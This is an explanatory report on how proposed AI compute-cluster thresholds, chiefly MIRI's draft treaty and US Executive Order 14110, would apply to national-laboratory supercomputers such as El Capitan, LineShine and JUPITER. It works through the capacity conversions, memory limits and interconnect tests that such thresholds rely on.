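# Scientific supercomputers and national laboratory machines under AI cluster thresholds

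## Scientific supercomputers, AI clusters and why a threshold catches both

A scientific supercomputer is a large, tightly linked computer that a state or research body buys mainly to run scientific or engineering simulations. An AI cluster is a group of linked chips that its owner uses mainly to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The two have grown alike, and both now join thousands of specialised processors with fast networks. Some proposals for controlling AI would require states to declare any cluster above a set computing capacity, called the cluster threshold, and to let outsiders monitor it. A machine above the threshold is a covered cluster. One draft sets the threshold at the capacity of 16 NVIDIA H100s, a common AI chip, and the largest scientific supercomputers exceed it many times over. At least one of these supercomputers exists to simulate nuclear weapons, so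 states that negotiate such a rule will have to decide how to treat it.

### What each machine computes

A simulation represents a physical system with numbers. To forecast the weather, for example, a program divides the atmosphere into a grid of millions or billions of cells and stores a few quantities for each, such as pressure, temperature and wind. The equations of motion give the change in a cell over a short interval, based on the values in that cell and the cells around it. The program applies them to every cell to move the whole atmosphere forward by one time step, then repeats this for thousands or millions of steps. Engineers simulate the flow of air over a wing in much the same way, as weapons designers do the first microseconds of a nuclear explosion.

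Halving the width of a grid's cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. In many methods the time step has to halve as well, because nothing may travel further than about one cell in a single step, so the job takes sixteen times as much arithmetic. No single processor can handle such a grid, so the program gives each processor a block of it. After every step, each processor exchanges the values along the edges of its block with its neighbours. Many programs also add up some quantity over the whole machine, such as the remaining error, before the next step can begin.

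Training an AI model is a different calculation. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers divide a batch of examples, such as passages of text, among the chips. Each chip runs its examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. The chips then average their results, use the average to adjust the weights, and start on the next batch. The largest networks do not fit on one chip either, so developers also split the network itself, and the chips have to pass intermediate results to each other within every batch.

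The chips in both kinds of machine work in lockstep. A chip that has finished its share waits for data from the others, and on slow links it may spend most of its time waiting. Buyers of both therefore spend heavily on the interconnect, the network that links the nodes (servers that each hold several processors). A simulation sends most of its data between neighbouring chips, while training combines results from all of them, but a network good enough for one job is generally good enough for the other. The two kinds of machine also use many of the same processors, because much of the arithmetic in both is multiplying and adding long rows of numbers. Accelerators, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side, do this far faster than ordinary processors. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100.

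### Speed, number formats and the TOP500

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a form of scientific notation. A machine's speed is the number of these steps it can do each second (FLOP/s), but the figure means little without the number format. FP64 uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about 16 decimal digits, while FP16 keeps about three and FP8 barely one. Most simulation needs FP64 because each step uses the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up. Most AI training uses 16 or 8 bits because each adjustment of the weights is a rough estimate anyway, so it tolerates less precise numbers. Shorter numbers are quicker to move and multiply, so the same machine is faster in FP16 than in FP64.

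Supercomputer owners usually quote speed in FP64 on High Performance LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations. The TOP500 project has ranked machines by this test since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. A machine that reaches 10^18 FP64 operations per second, or one exaFLOP/s, counts as exascale. Five machines have reached this speed. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten since June when it released its latest list on 16 November 2026. The speeds below come from the June table.

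| Machine | Owner | Country | Main job | LINPACK speed (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | China | Scientific computing, with some provision for AI | 2.198 |
| 2. El Capitan | Department of Energy, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | United States | Nuclear weapons simulation | 1.809 |
| 3. Frontier | Department of Energy, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | United States | Open scientific research | 1.353 |
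| 4. Aurora | Department of Energy, Argonne National Laboratory | United States | Open scientific research | 1.012 |
| 5. JUPITER Booster | EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich | Germany | European scientific research, including AI | 1.000 |

El Capitan is the only one of the five machines dedicated to weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy in charge of US warheads, uses it for stockpile stewardship, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable through simulation and laboratory experiments, without explosive tests. LineShine's purpose is less clear from outside. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, describes a design that combines scientific with "intelligent" computing, which in Chinese usage means AI.

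The order of the list depends on which measure of speed is used. LINPACK measures the speed a machine achieves, while peak is what its chips could do in theory if every arithmetic unit were always busy. El Capitan would rank first by peak, with 2.821 exaFLOP/s to LineShine's 2.736. On a variant of LINPACK that does much of its work in shorter number formats, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its FP64 LINPACK score. On HPCG, whose demands on memory and network are closer to those of real simulations, it reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s. That is about one per cent of its LINPACK score, but still the best HPCG result in the world. Anyone drafting a threshold has to choose one of these measures, and drafters have so far chosen theoretical peak, which for a scientific machine is far above the speed users get in practice.

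The TOP500 is also an incomplete list of the world's large computers, because owners choose whether to submit results. TOP500 noted in November that LineShine was the only big system reported from China. The companies with the largest AI clusters mostly don't submit results either. Microsoft is an exception, and its Eagle, a cloud system built on H100s, ranks seventh, between two machines owned by the Italian oil company Eni. The ranking therefore already includes both AI clusters and scientific supercomputers.

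### What a cluster threshold is for

These rules target the training of powerful AI models, and they cover computers as a means of checking that training. Models trained with more arithmetic have tended to be more capable, so a limit on the total FLOP of a training run is a rough limit on what the model can do. Inspectors cannot determine that total from a finished model, but large training runs need a great many chips, which are expensive, specialised objects that inspectors can find, count and watch. The rules therefore require any group of chips that could exceed the training limit to be declared.

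Two texts set thresholds for such a duty. The stricter is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI that far surpasses people, and it would cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The looser is US Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make owners report clusters with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, about 6,300 times the MIRI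 threshold. The order required only reports, with no foreign inspectors and no cap on training, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

The MIRI line follows from the draft's limits on training runs. The draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP and makes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP subject to approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the speed the chips sustain. Sixteen H100s working in FP8 at half their peak sustain about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so they would reach the lower limit in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. Scher and colleagues accept as minimal the risk that someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the lower limit.

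The same calculation gives a very different answer for a scientific supercomputer. A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s, as JUPITER does on LINPACK, would pass 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. Training would use the chips less efficiently than LINPACK does, but it would run in shorter number formats, in which the chips are several times faster, so twelve days is a fair first estimate. If inspectors looked only at company data centres, a government with a machine of this class could train a forbidden model during a short break in its scientific work.

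This is why the draft makes no exceptions based on a machine's purpose. Scher and colleagues end their list of examples of covered clusters with "every supercomputer". They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so inspectors must monitor any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI models if their combined capacity exceeds the threshold. Even JUPITER, the slowest of the five, exceeds 16 H100s more than sixty times over on its FP64 speed alone. A rule based on declared purpose would also be easy to abuse, because a state could describe a new AI cluster as a climate computer.

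Governments would have 120 days to place every covered cluster in a facility declared to a new international technical body, and they would have to update a register of the chips, their locations and their interconnects at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then continuously check how the owner used the chips, possibly using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the machine off. This last rule would be awkward for a weapons laboratory, which may have good reason to refuse the measurements that would let its machine keep running.

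How low the threshold should be is debatable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Unless research slows, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same assurance, and the draft already mentions 8 H100s as a possible revision. But smaller clusters are harder to detect, which favours a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues write that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. They also call their figures best guesses that need further study. A negotiated threshold could well be much higher, and at the level of Executive Order 14110 it is far less clear that the scientific machines would count at all.

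### The state of negotiations

As of December 2026, no agreement with a cluster threshold is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency between states. Governments and the United Nations are still calling for talks. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua,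 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, followed on 30 November by calling for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and the public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on these points.

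Neither Guterres's nor Burnham's list of elements includes a cap on training or a count of chips. But both men want independent checks, and a cluster threshold is one of the few worked-out proposals for what outsiders would check when a state denies that it is training anything. Xinhua reported that participants in the Barbados summit also wanted shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries, particularly in the Global South, a basic level of computing power. A threshold would complicate this, because any pool of useful size would be a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. So the weapons laboratories would not be the only public bodies with a stake in how the threshold treats non-commercial machines.

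### Three choices for the scientific machines

Governments that adopt a cluster threshold could exempt scientific supercomputers, by name or as a category. This would protect the laboratories' secrets but leave some of the most powerful publicly owned computers outside the monitoring. Governments could instead cover the machines, on the same terms as commercial data centres or on terms adapted to classified work, but they would then need inspection methods compatible with a weapons programme. Or they could write a technical test into the rule and choose which clusters inspectors must watch based on interconnect speed, chip type or evidence of what the machine has been running.

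## Where the largest machines fall when capacity is counted

Whichever of these options governments choose, they first have to measure the machines. This is difficult because a supercomputer's speed depends on the number format. JUPITER's FP16 peak, for example, is about nineteen times its FP64 peak.

### The two thresholds in exact terms

Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, the speed of a single H100. They also state it in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that US export-control officials introduced in 2023 to decide which chips need a licence:

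TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does 494.5 trillion of these steps per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. These speeds exclude gains from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that lets vendors advertise up to twice the ordinary speed.

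The draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is 15,824 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 253,184. A single H100 also has a TPP of 15,824, because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length, which happens to be 16, the same as the number of chips.

A cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total on 16 H100s, is also covered, however slow its chips are. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added this limit because an evader could otherwise have kept thousands of chips in small groups, each below the speed limit, and trained one model across them over the internet. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of doing so and forces the evader to hide five times as many groups.

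The memory limit has the side effect of covering some small research clusters, because chips for scientific machines tend to have a lot of memory for their speed. AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, has 128 GB of memory and does 383 trillion FP16 operations per second. Eleven of them exceed the 1,280 GB limit, although together they are only about as fast as four H100s. A university department with three Frontier-type nodes would own a covered cluster.

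Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Owners would have excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which could be "integer or floating-point". The department did not specify a number format, which affects whether a machine reaches the threshold. Reaching 10^20 takes about 101,000 H100s in FP16 but half as many in FP8.

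The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It does not seem to have expected reports from laboratories, although its definition of a company was broad enough to include academic institutions and research centres.

### Converting the five machines

TOP500 publishes each machine's peak in FP64, so the quickest way to convert it to H100-equivalents is to multiply the peak by 64 bits and divide by an H100's TPP of 15,824. LineShine's peak is 2,735.82 petaFLOP/s, or 2,735,820 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 175 million, or 11,065 H100-equivalents.

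This method is only accurate for a chip that runs four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, since FP16 numbers are a quarter as long. Chips designed for AI have much more circuitry for short numbers than that ratio implies. Microsoft's Eagle, for example, contains 14,400 H100s, but its FP64 peak converts to only 3,425 H100-equivalents, so the method misses about three-quarters of its capacity.

A better count starts from the number of chips. TOP500 lists only each machine's total cores, but that total includes the small processing units inside the accelerators, so the number of chips can be found by division. Each of JUPITER's Grace Hopper superchips has 72 ordinary cores and 132 GPU units, or 204 in total. Dividing JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores by 204 gives exactly 23,536 superchips, and the totals for the other machines also divide evenly. The FP16 columns below show these chip counts multiplied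 by the speeds that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA advertise.

| Machine | FP64 peak (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents from FP64 | Chips | FP16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 11,065 | 45,360 LX2 | about 10.9 (assumed) | about 11,100 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 11,410 | 45,000 MI300A | 44.1 | 44,600 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 8,314 | 38,416 MI250X | 14.7 | 14,900 |
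| Aurora | 1.980 | 8,008 | 63,744 GPU Max | 30 to 53 | 30,400 to 54,100 |
| JUPITER | 1.226 | 4,960 | 23,536 GH200 | 23.3 | 23,500 |

Two of the FP16 figures are uncertain. Aurora's depends on the clock speed. Intel advertises 839 trillion operations per second for each chip at its top speed of 1.6 GHz, but TOP500's FP64 peak for Aurora implies that the chips run at about 0.9 GHz, which is the speed the lower figure assumes. LineShine has no accelerators, and the table assumes that its processors run four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, as ordinary processors often do. Its score of 7.92 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-format LINPACK, equal to about 8,000 H100s, makes that plausible but does not prove it. Whether a machine without accelerators should count at all depends on chip type, not capacity.

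The figure for Frontier is more certain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, lists a cluster of 37,632 MI250X chips at 14.4 exaFLOP/s in FP16, or the same 383 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

The choice of format changes the machines' ranking as well as their counted capacity. JUPITER is the smallest of the five in FP64 but larger than both Frontier and LineShine in FP16. LineShine, the fastest machine in the world on LINPACK, is probably the smallest of the five in FP16. Scher and colleagues do not specify which format to use when a chip's TPP differs between them. Negotiators would have to settle this. The highest value is the safest choice, because an owner who wanted a low count could otherwise report in FP64.

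None of this affects the result under the MIRI draft. Even JUPITER's FP64 figure, the lowest in the table, is 310 times the threshold, and El Capitan's FP16 figure is almost 2,800 times the threshold. El Capitan also exceeds the memory limit by a factor of about 4,500.

The outcome is closer under the executive order. In FP16, all five machines fall short of the 10^20 threshold, with El Capitan at 44 per cent of it and Aurora between 30 and 53 per cent. In 8-bit formats, El Capitan reaches about 88 per cent, and Aurora reaches 1.07 × 10^20, just over the threshold, if its chips run at Intel's full advertised speed for 8-bit integers. That is the most generous reading, since developers rarely train models in 8-bit integers and Aurora's chips probably run more slowly than advertised. Still, an owner and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether Aurora was above the threshold.

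### Solstice and Lux

The US Department of Energy is also buying machines for its laboratories that are AI clusters by any measure. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips for Argonne, and Lux, a system of AMD MI355X chips for Oak Ridge. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second, 2.5 times as many as an H100. Solstice would therefore have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times as many as El Capitan, and 2.5 times the capacity set by the executive order's threshold.

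The department's headline figure was far higher, at 2,200 exaFLOP/s for Solstice and Equinox combined, the latter a smaller machine with 10,000 of the same chips. That figure is for a 4-bit format with sparsity. In FP16 without sparsity, the two machines' 110,000 chips do about 275 exaFLOP/s, an eighth as much.

An MI355X is about as fast as a Blackwell chip, so Lux would need roughly 40,000 of them to reach 10^20. Five MI355Xs would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit. An exemption for everything a national laboratory owns would cover Solstice and Lux as well as Frontier and Aurora, so negotiators would need a narrower rule to exempt only the simulation machines.

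### Counting by volume: the 2022 export rule

A capacity threshold also needs a rule for which chips to add together. Scher and colleagues count all chips that are "physically co-located", such as three H100 servers in the same building, but they do not say how far apart chips must be to count separately. US officials set a limit on physical space in October 2022, when they restricted exports of chips and parts bound for supercomputers in China. They defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64, or 200 in the 32-bit format FP32, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, or 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks six and a half feet high.

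All five machines are far above 100 petaFLOP/s, with JUPITER at 12 times that figure and El Capitan at 28 times. AI clusters also qualify. By TOP500's figures, each of Eagle's H100s can perform about 59 trillion FP64 operations per second, so around 1,700 of them qualify as a supercomputer if they are housed close enough together. The FP32 alternative is useful because it covers AI chips whose makers have reduced FP64 performance.

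Inspectors can easily check a volume by measuring the hall, without learning anything about the programs that run in it. But an owner can easily avoid a density limit by spreading the machine out. If an owner spread 300 petaFLOP/s evenly over four times the permitted space, no block of 41,600 cubic feet would hold more than 75 petaFLOP/s, and fibre links across a large hall would still be good enough for training. Density suited an export rule because supercomputers were normally built with dense racks and the buyer had to place an order before building anything. It suits inspections less well, because a state that wanted to hide training capacity would use a bigger building.

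### A line that moves

Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, and the largest AI clusters passed 10^20 some time ago. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative threshold instead. It covers about 500 machines that started work between 2019 and 2025, based on public data. It counts a machine as an AI supercomputer if it had chips that could accelerate AI work and at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. Speed here means a machine's highest theoretical speed in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format.

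On this definition, the speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold each year, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from better ones. The leader in 2019 was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 accelerators. By March 2025 it was Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips. Its speed was 2.0 × 10^20 FP16 operations per second, more than 50 times Summit's and twice the executive order's threshold. Companies' share of total capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to below 20. These shares are rough because the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI capacity. The public share may be even lower, since companies such as Google disclose very little about where they use their own chips.

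Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a database that grew out of the same work, put El Capitan at less than a quarter of Colossus's speed in May 2025 and described it as the largest known public AI supercomputer. That fits the table's figure of 44.1 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan. The ranking also suggests that the lower estimate for Aurora is right, since Aurora would be ahead of El Capitan at Intel's full advertised speed.

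According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI machine has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It reached about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus site took the lead, and Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second in November, at about 946 megawatts, behind a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037. Power is only a loose guide to speed, but sites of this size are consistent with a leader at around a million H100-equivalents. A threshold of 1 per cent of the leader's capacity would then be about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 11,000 if the projection for Colossus 2 was right.

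El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER comfortably pass the higher of these thresholds, with about 4, 3 and 2 per cent of the leader's speed. Frontier would pass with its 14,900 H100-equivalents in FP16, but Pilz and colleagues compare machines in their fastest format, which leaves it with only about 7,400, below the threshold. The H100 doubles its speed from FP16 to FP8, as El Capitan's chips do, while Frontier's MI250X chips gain nothing. Epoch likewise divides a machine's highest speed by the H100's speed in FP8, and warns that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement". LineShine, at roughly 11,000, is right at the threshold if its processors keep getting faster in shorter number formats, and below it if they do not.

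The other machines will also fall below 1 per cent of the leading site within a few years if AI companies keep building. Scientific machines change slowly. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history. JUPITER will drop below 1 per cent once the leading site passes about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch lists a site that should reach 3.5 million in November 2027. El Capitan would stay above 1 per cent for longer, because the leading site would have to pass about 4.46 million and the largest on Epoch's schedule reaches 3.7 million in January 2028.

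Pilz and colleagues apply their test once, when a machine starts work, which suits a study of trends. Inspectors would have to repeat it, and scientific machines would then drop out of monitoring even though they could do as much as before. Dropping them makes little sense under an agreement with a fixed limit on training runs, because a cluster just below today's 1 per cent line could perform 10^24 operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows for a training run, in about a day. A relative line is better suited to a looser agreement that only aims to monitor whoever is near the front in AI development.

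### Is 16 too low?

Some critics of the MIRI threshold take its purpose seriously, and their main objection is that 16 chips are far too few to build a frontier model. The largest training runs at the time of the draft used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s working in FP16 at half their peak would need nearly 2,000 years for that, or about 200 years if better algorithms cut the work tenfold. With the same tenfold saving, a secret project with 64 chips would still need about 50 years, and raising the threshold to 64 would spare many small laboratories and companies from having to register.

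MIRI considers the frontier the wrong comparison because the draft stops training far below it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and that current frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it makes sense to brake early. It also expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, by which time better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more capable than it is now. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the limit, which is long enough that someone might notice. Sixty-four would need about six months, and they would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring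 begins, in under two days.

This is a fair reply if one accepts the limit of 10^24, but much of the disagreement is then about that number. MIRI says it is not committed to its thresholds. It also admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, a drawback it chose not to weigh heavily. That is a serious weakness in an arms-control rule, because states that cannot detect violations at the threshold will suspect each other of them.

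The dispute hardly matters for the five scientific machines. If negotiators chose a threshold at which a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a month instead of two years, the threshold would be about 390 H100s by the same arithmetic. JUPITER's lowest figure, 4,960, is more than twelve times as high. To exempt all five machines, the threshold would have to be above 45,000 H100-equivalents, or above 54,000 if Aurora's chips ran at full speed. A cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run in hours.

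The height of the threshold matters much more for universities and smaller research centres, which might own a few dozen accelerators and have no staff to deal with inspectors. Their position would also be less stable, because the head of the draft's technical body could lower the threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would stand for thirty days before the United States and China had to approve it.

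Scher and colleagues also consider bringing clusters in by stages. Governments would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give cheats more time to hide chips. All five scientific machines would fall in the second stage if their capacity were counted in FP16. If it were counted from their FP64 peaks, only El Capitan and LineShine would, and Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER would come in later with the smaller clusters.

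## The interconnect test

The 2022 export rule used the volume of the room to decide which chips to count together. Other drafters have used an interconnect test, in which the speed of the links between nodes helps decide whether chips count as one covered cluster. They chose this test because chips can only train one model together if they exchange results quickly. The test exempts almost no simulation machines from a rule aimed at AI, because simulation needs fast links too.

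Engineers measure link speed in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Eight bits make a byte, so a 100 Gbit/s link moves 12.5 gigabytes (GB) each second.

### What the clauses require

| Text | Location | Link speed | Capacity | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | A single data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | All three |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | No condition | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20 operations per second | Both |
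| MIRI draft (2025) | Same place | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | Capacity, plus either location, link speed or joint work |

A cluster had to meet every condition in the executive order, so one with slow links was exempt however many chips it had. The order covered machines that fast networking connected "transitively". If fast links join machine A to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster without a direct link. This suits real networks, where traffic passes through several switches, but an owner with 150,000 H100s could evade the rule by splitting them into two halves joined only by links of exactly 100 Gbit/s. Each half would do about 7.4 × 10^19 FP16 operations per second, and neither would be reportable. The order did not limit the number of these slower links, so a thousand in parallel could still move 12,500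 GB per second between the halves.

Scher and colleagues treat chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to do work together. Any one of these is enough, so an owner who slowed every link in a hall would still have a cluster. Link speed only matters for chips in different places. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

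A covered cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the capacity limit. Read literally, a set of chips needs no network, so all the chips in a country would be one cluster. That can hardly be the intended meaning, since owners may keep smaller groups of chips outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines them. The wording also leaves unclear whether inspectors should add up the bandwidth between each pair of servers or across the whole group. If they added it across the group, thirty university departments with connections of 1 Gbit/s each would exceed the bandwidth limit.

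The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register, tripled the order's link-speed threshold and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. Two sites joined by a fast enough fibre connection would have counted as one cluster. The department asked for comments on the new figures but did not explain them. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump rescinded the order behind it. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

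A later US definition does not include link speed. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 White House order, covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". The order is meant to speed up construction, so its drafters had no reason to separate simulation from AI. Each of the five scientific machines draws less than 50 megawatts.

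### How fast the links are

TOP500 lists the interconnect of each machine. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora use Slingshot-11, which its maker HPE rates at 200 Gbit/s per port. Each JUPITER node has four InfiniBand NDR200 links, also at 200 Gbit/s each. InfiniBand is a type of network common in both supercomputers and AI clusters. LineShine uses a Chinese network called LingQi, which carries 1,600 Gbit/s per node according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The last column below shows each node's link speed divided by its FP16 peak.

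| Machine | Links per node | Total per node (Gbit/s) | Gbit/s per petaFLOP/s of FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 8 or 16 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| El Capitan | 4 × 200 | 800 | 204 |
| Frontier | 4 × 200 | 800 | 522 |
| Aurora | 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 320 to 570 |
| JUPITER | 4 × 200 | 800 | 202 |
| AI server with eight H100s | 8 × 400 | 3,200 | 404 |
| AI server with eight Blackwell Ultras | 8 × 800 | 6,400 | about 320 |

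Every machine exceeds all three interconnect thresholds when bandwidth is counted per node. The slowest have 800 Gbit/s per node, which is 32 times the MIRI threshold, eight times the executive order's and 2.7 times the Commerce Department's. The interconnect condition would therefore not have exempted any of these machines from the order. Only the capacity condition could have, and all five were below its threshold of 10^20 in FP16.

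The result changes if the limit applies to each link separately. Neither the executive order nor the Commerce proposal specified whether it did. A 200 Gbit/s link exceeds the order's limit but not the Commerce Department's, while the 400 Gbit/s links of an H100 server exceed both. On this reading, the Commerce proposal would have exempted the scientific machines but still covered the newer AI clusters. However, it would have separated machines by age, since AI servers of the generation before the H100 also had 200 Gbit/s links, and the next scientific machines will have faster ones. Owners could also have avoided the limit easily, because NDR200 is a 400 Gbit/s switch port that NVIDIA lets customers split in two.

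LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer on LINPACK, is a borderline case even for the order's lower figure, which covered links of "over" 100 Gbit/s. Dongarra describes eight network ports per node, which would make 200 Gbit/s each. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, concluded in *ISC'26 recap* (2026) that each node has two separate 800 Gbit/s connections, probably built from 100 Gbit/s switch ports. He based this on a diagram that the machine's chief designer showed at the conference in Hamburg. If officials had counted single ports, the order might not have covered the machine.

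Drafters would also have to choose where in the network to measure. Lockwood estimates that LineShine's network narrows by a factor of 7.67 between the nodes and the top layer of switches, which saves money on optical cables. If every node sent data to the far side of the machine at once, each would get about 209 Gbit/s instead of 1,600. That lower speed is above the executive order's figure and below the Commerce Department's. A definition based on a node's total link speed is easier to check, because an inspector can read it off the equipment.

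### Bytes moved per step

A worked example of each calculation shows why the two kinds of buyer pay for similar networks. Both examples use a node like El Capitan's, with 800 Gbit/s (100 GB per second) of links and peaks of about 250 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 3,900 trillion in FP16. The job sizes are assumed round numbers.

Suppose each node in the simulation holds a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells with five FP64 quantities in each, or 40 GB of data. If one time step takes 1,000 operations per cell, the node has 10^12 operations to do. Simulations spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume the node reaches 5 per cent of its FP64 peak, which makes the step take 80 milliseconds. Before the next step, the node has to send its neighbours the cells along the faces of its block. If the method needs two layers of cells, each of the six faces holds 2 million cells,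 or 80 MB, and the node sends 480 MB in all. El Capitan's links carry that in about 5 milliseconds.

In the training run, each node holds a full copy of a network with 10 billion weights and processes a batch of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each node performs about 6 × 10^15 operations, which takes three seconds at about half the FP16 peak. The nodes then average their proposed adjustments to the weights, which come to 20 GB per node at two bytes per weight. They usually do this in a ring. Each node passes a slice of its numbers to the next node, which adds its own, and a second trip round the ring distributes the totals. Each node therefore sends nearly 40 GB per batch, which takes 0.4 seconds.

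Slower links lengthen both the simulation and the training run. The simulation in the table below runs for 1.5 million steps, the same number as a turbulence simulation on LineShine that Dongarra describes. The training run does 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's upper limit, on 100 nodes.

| Links per node | Simulation step | Whole simulation | Training step | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
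| 800 Gbit/s | 0.085 s | 1.5 days | 3.4 s | 66 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 0.12 s | 2.1 days | 6.2 s | 120 days |
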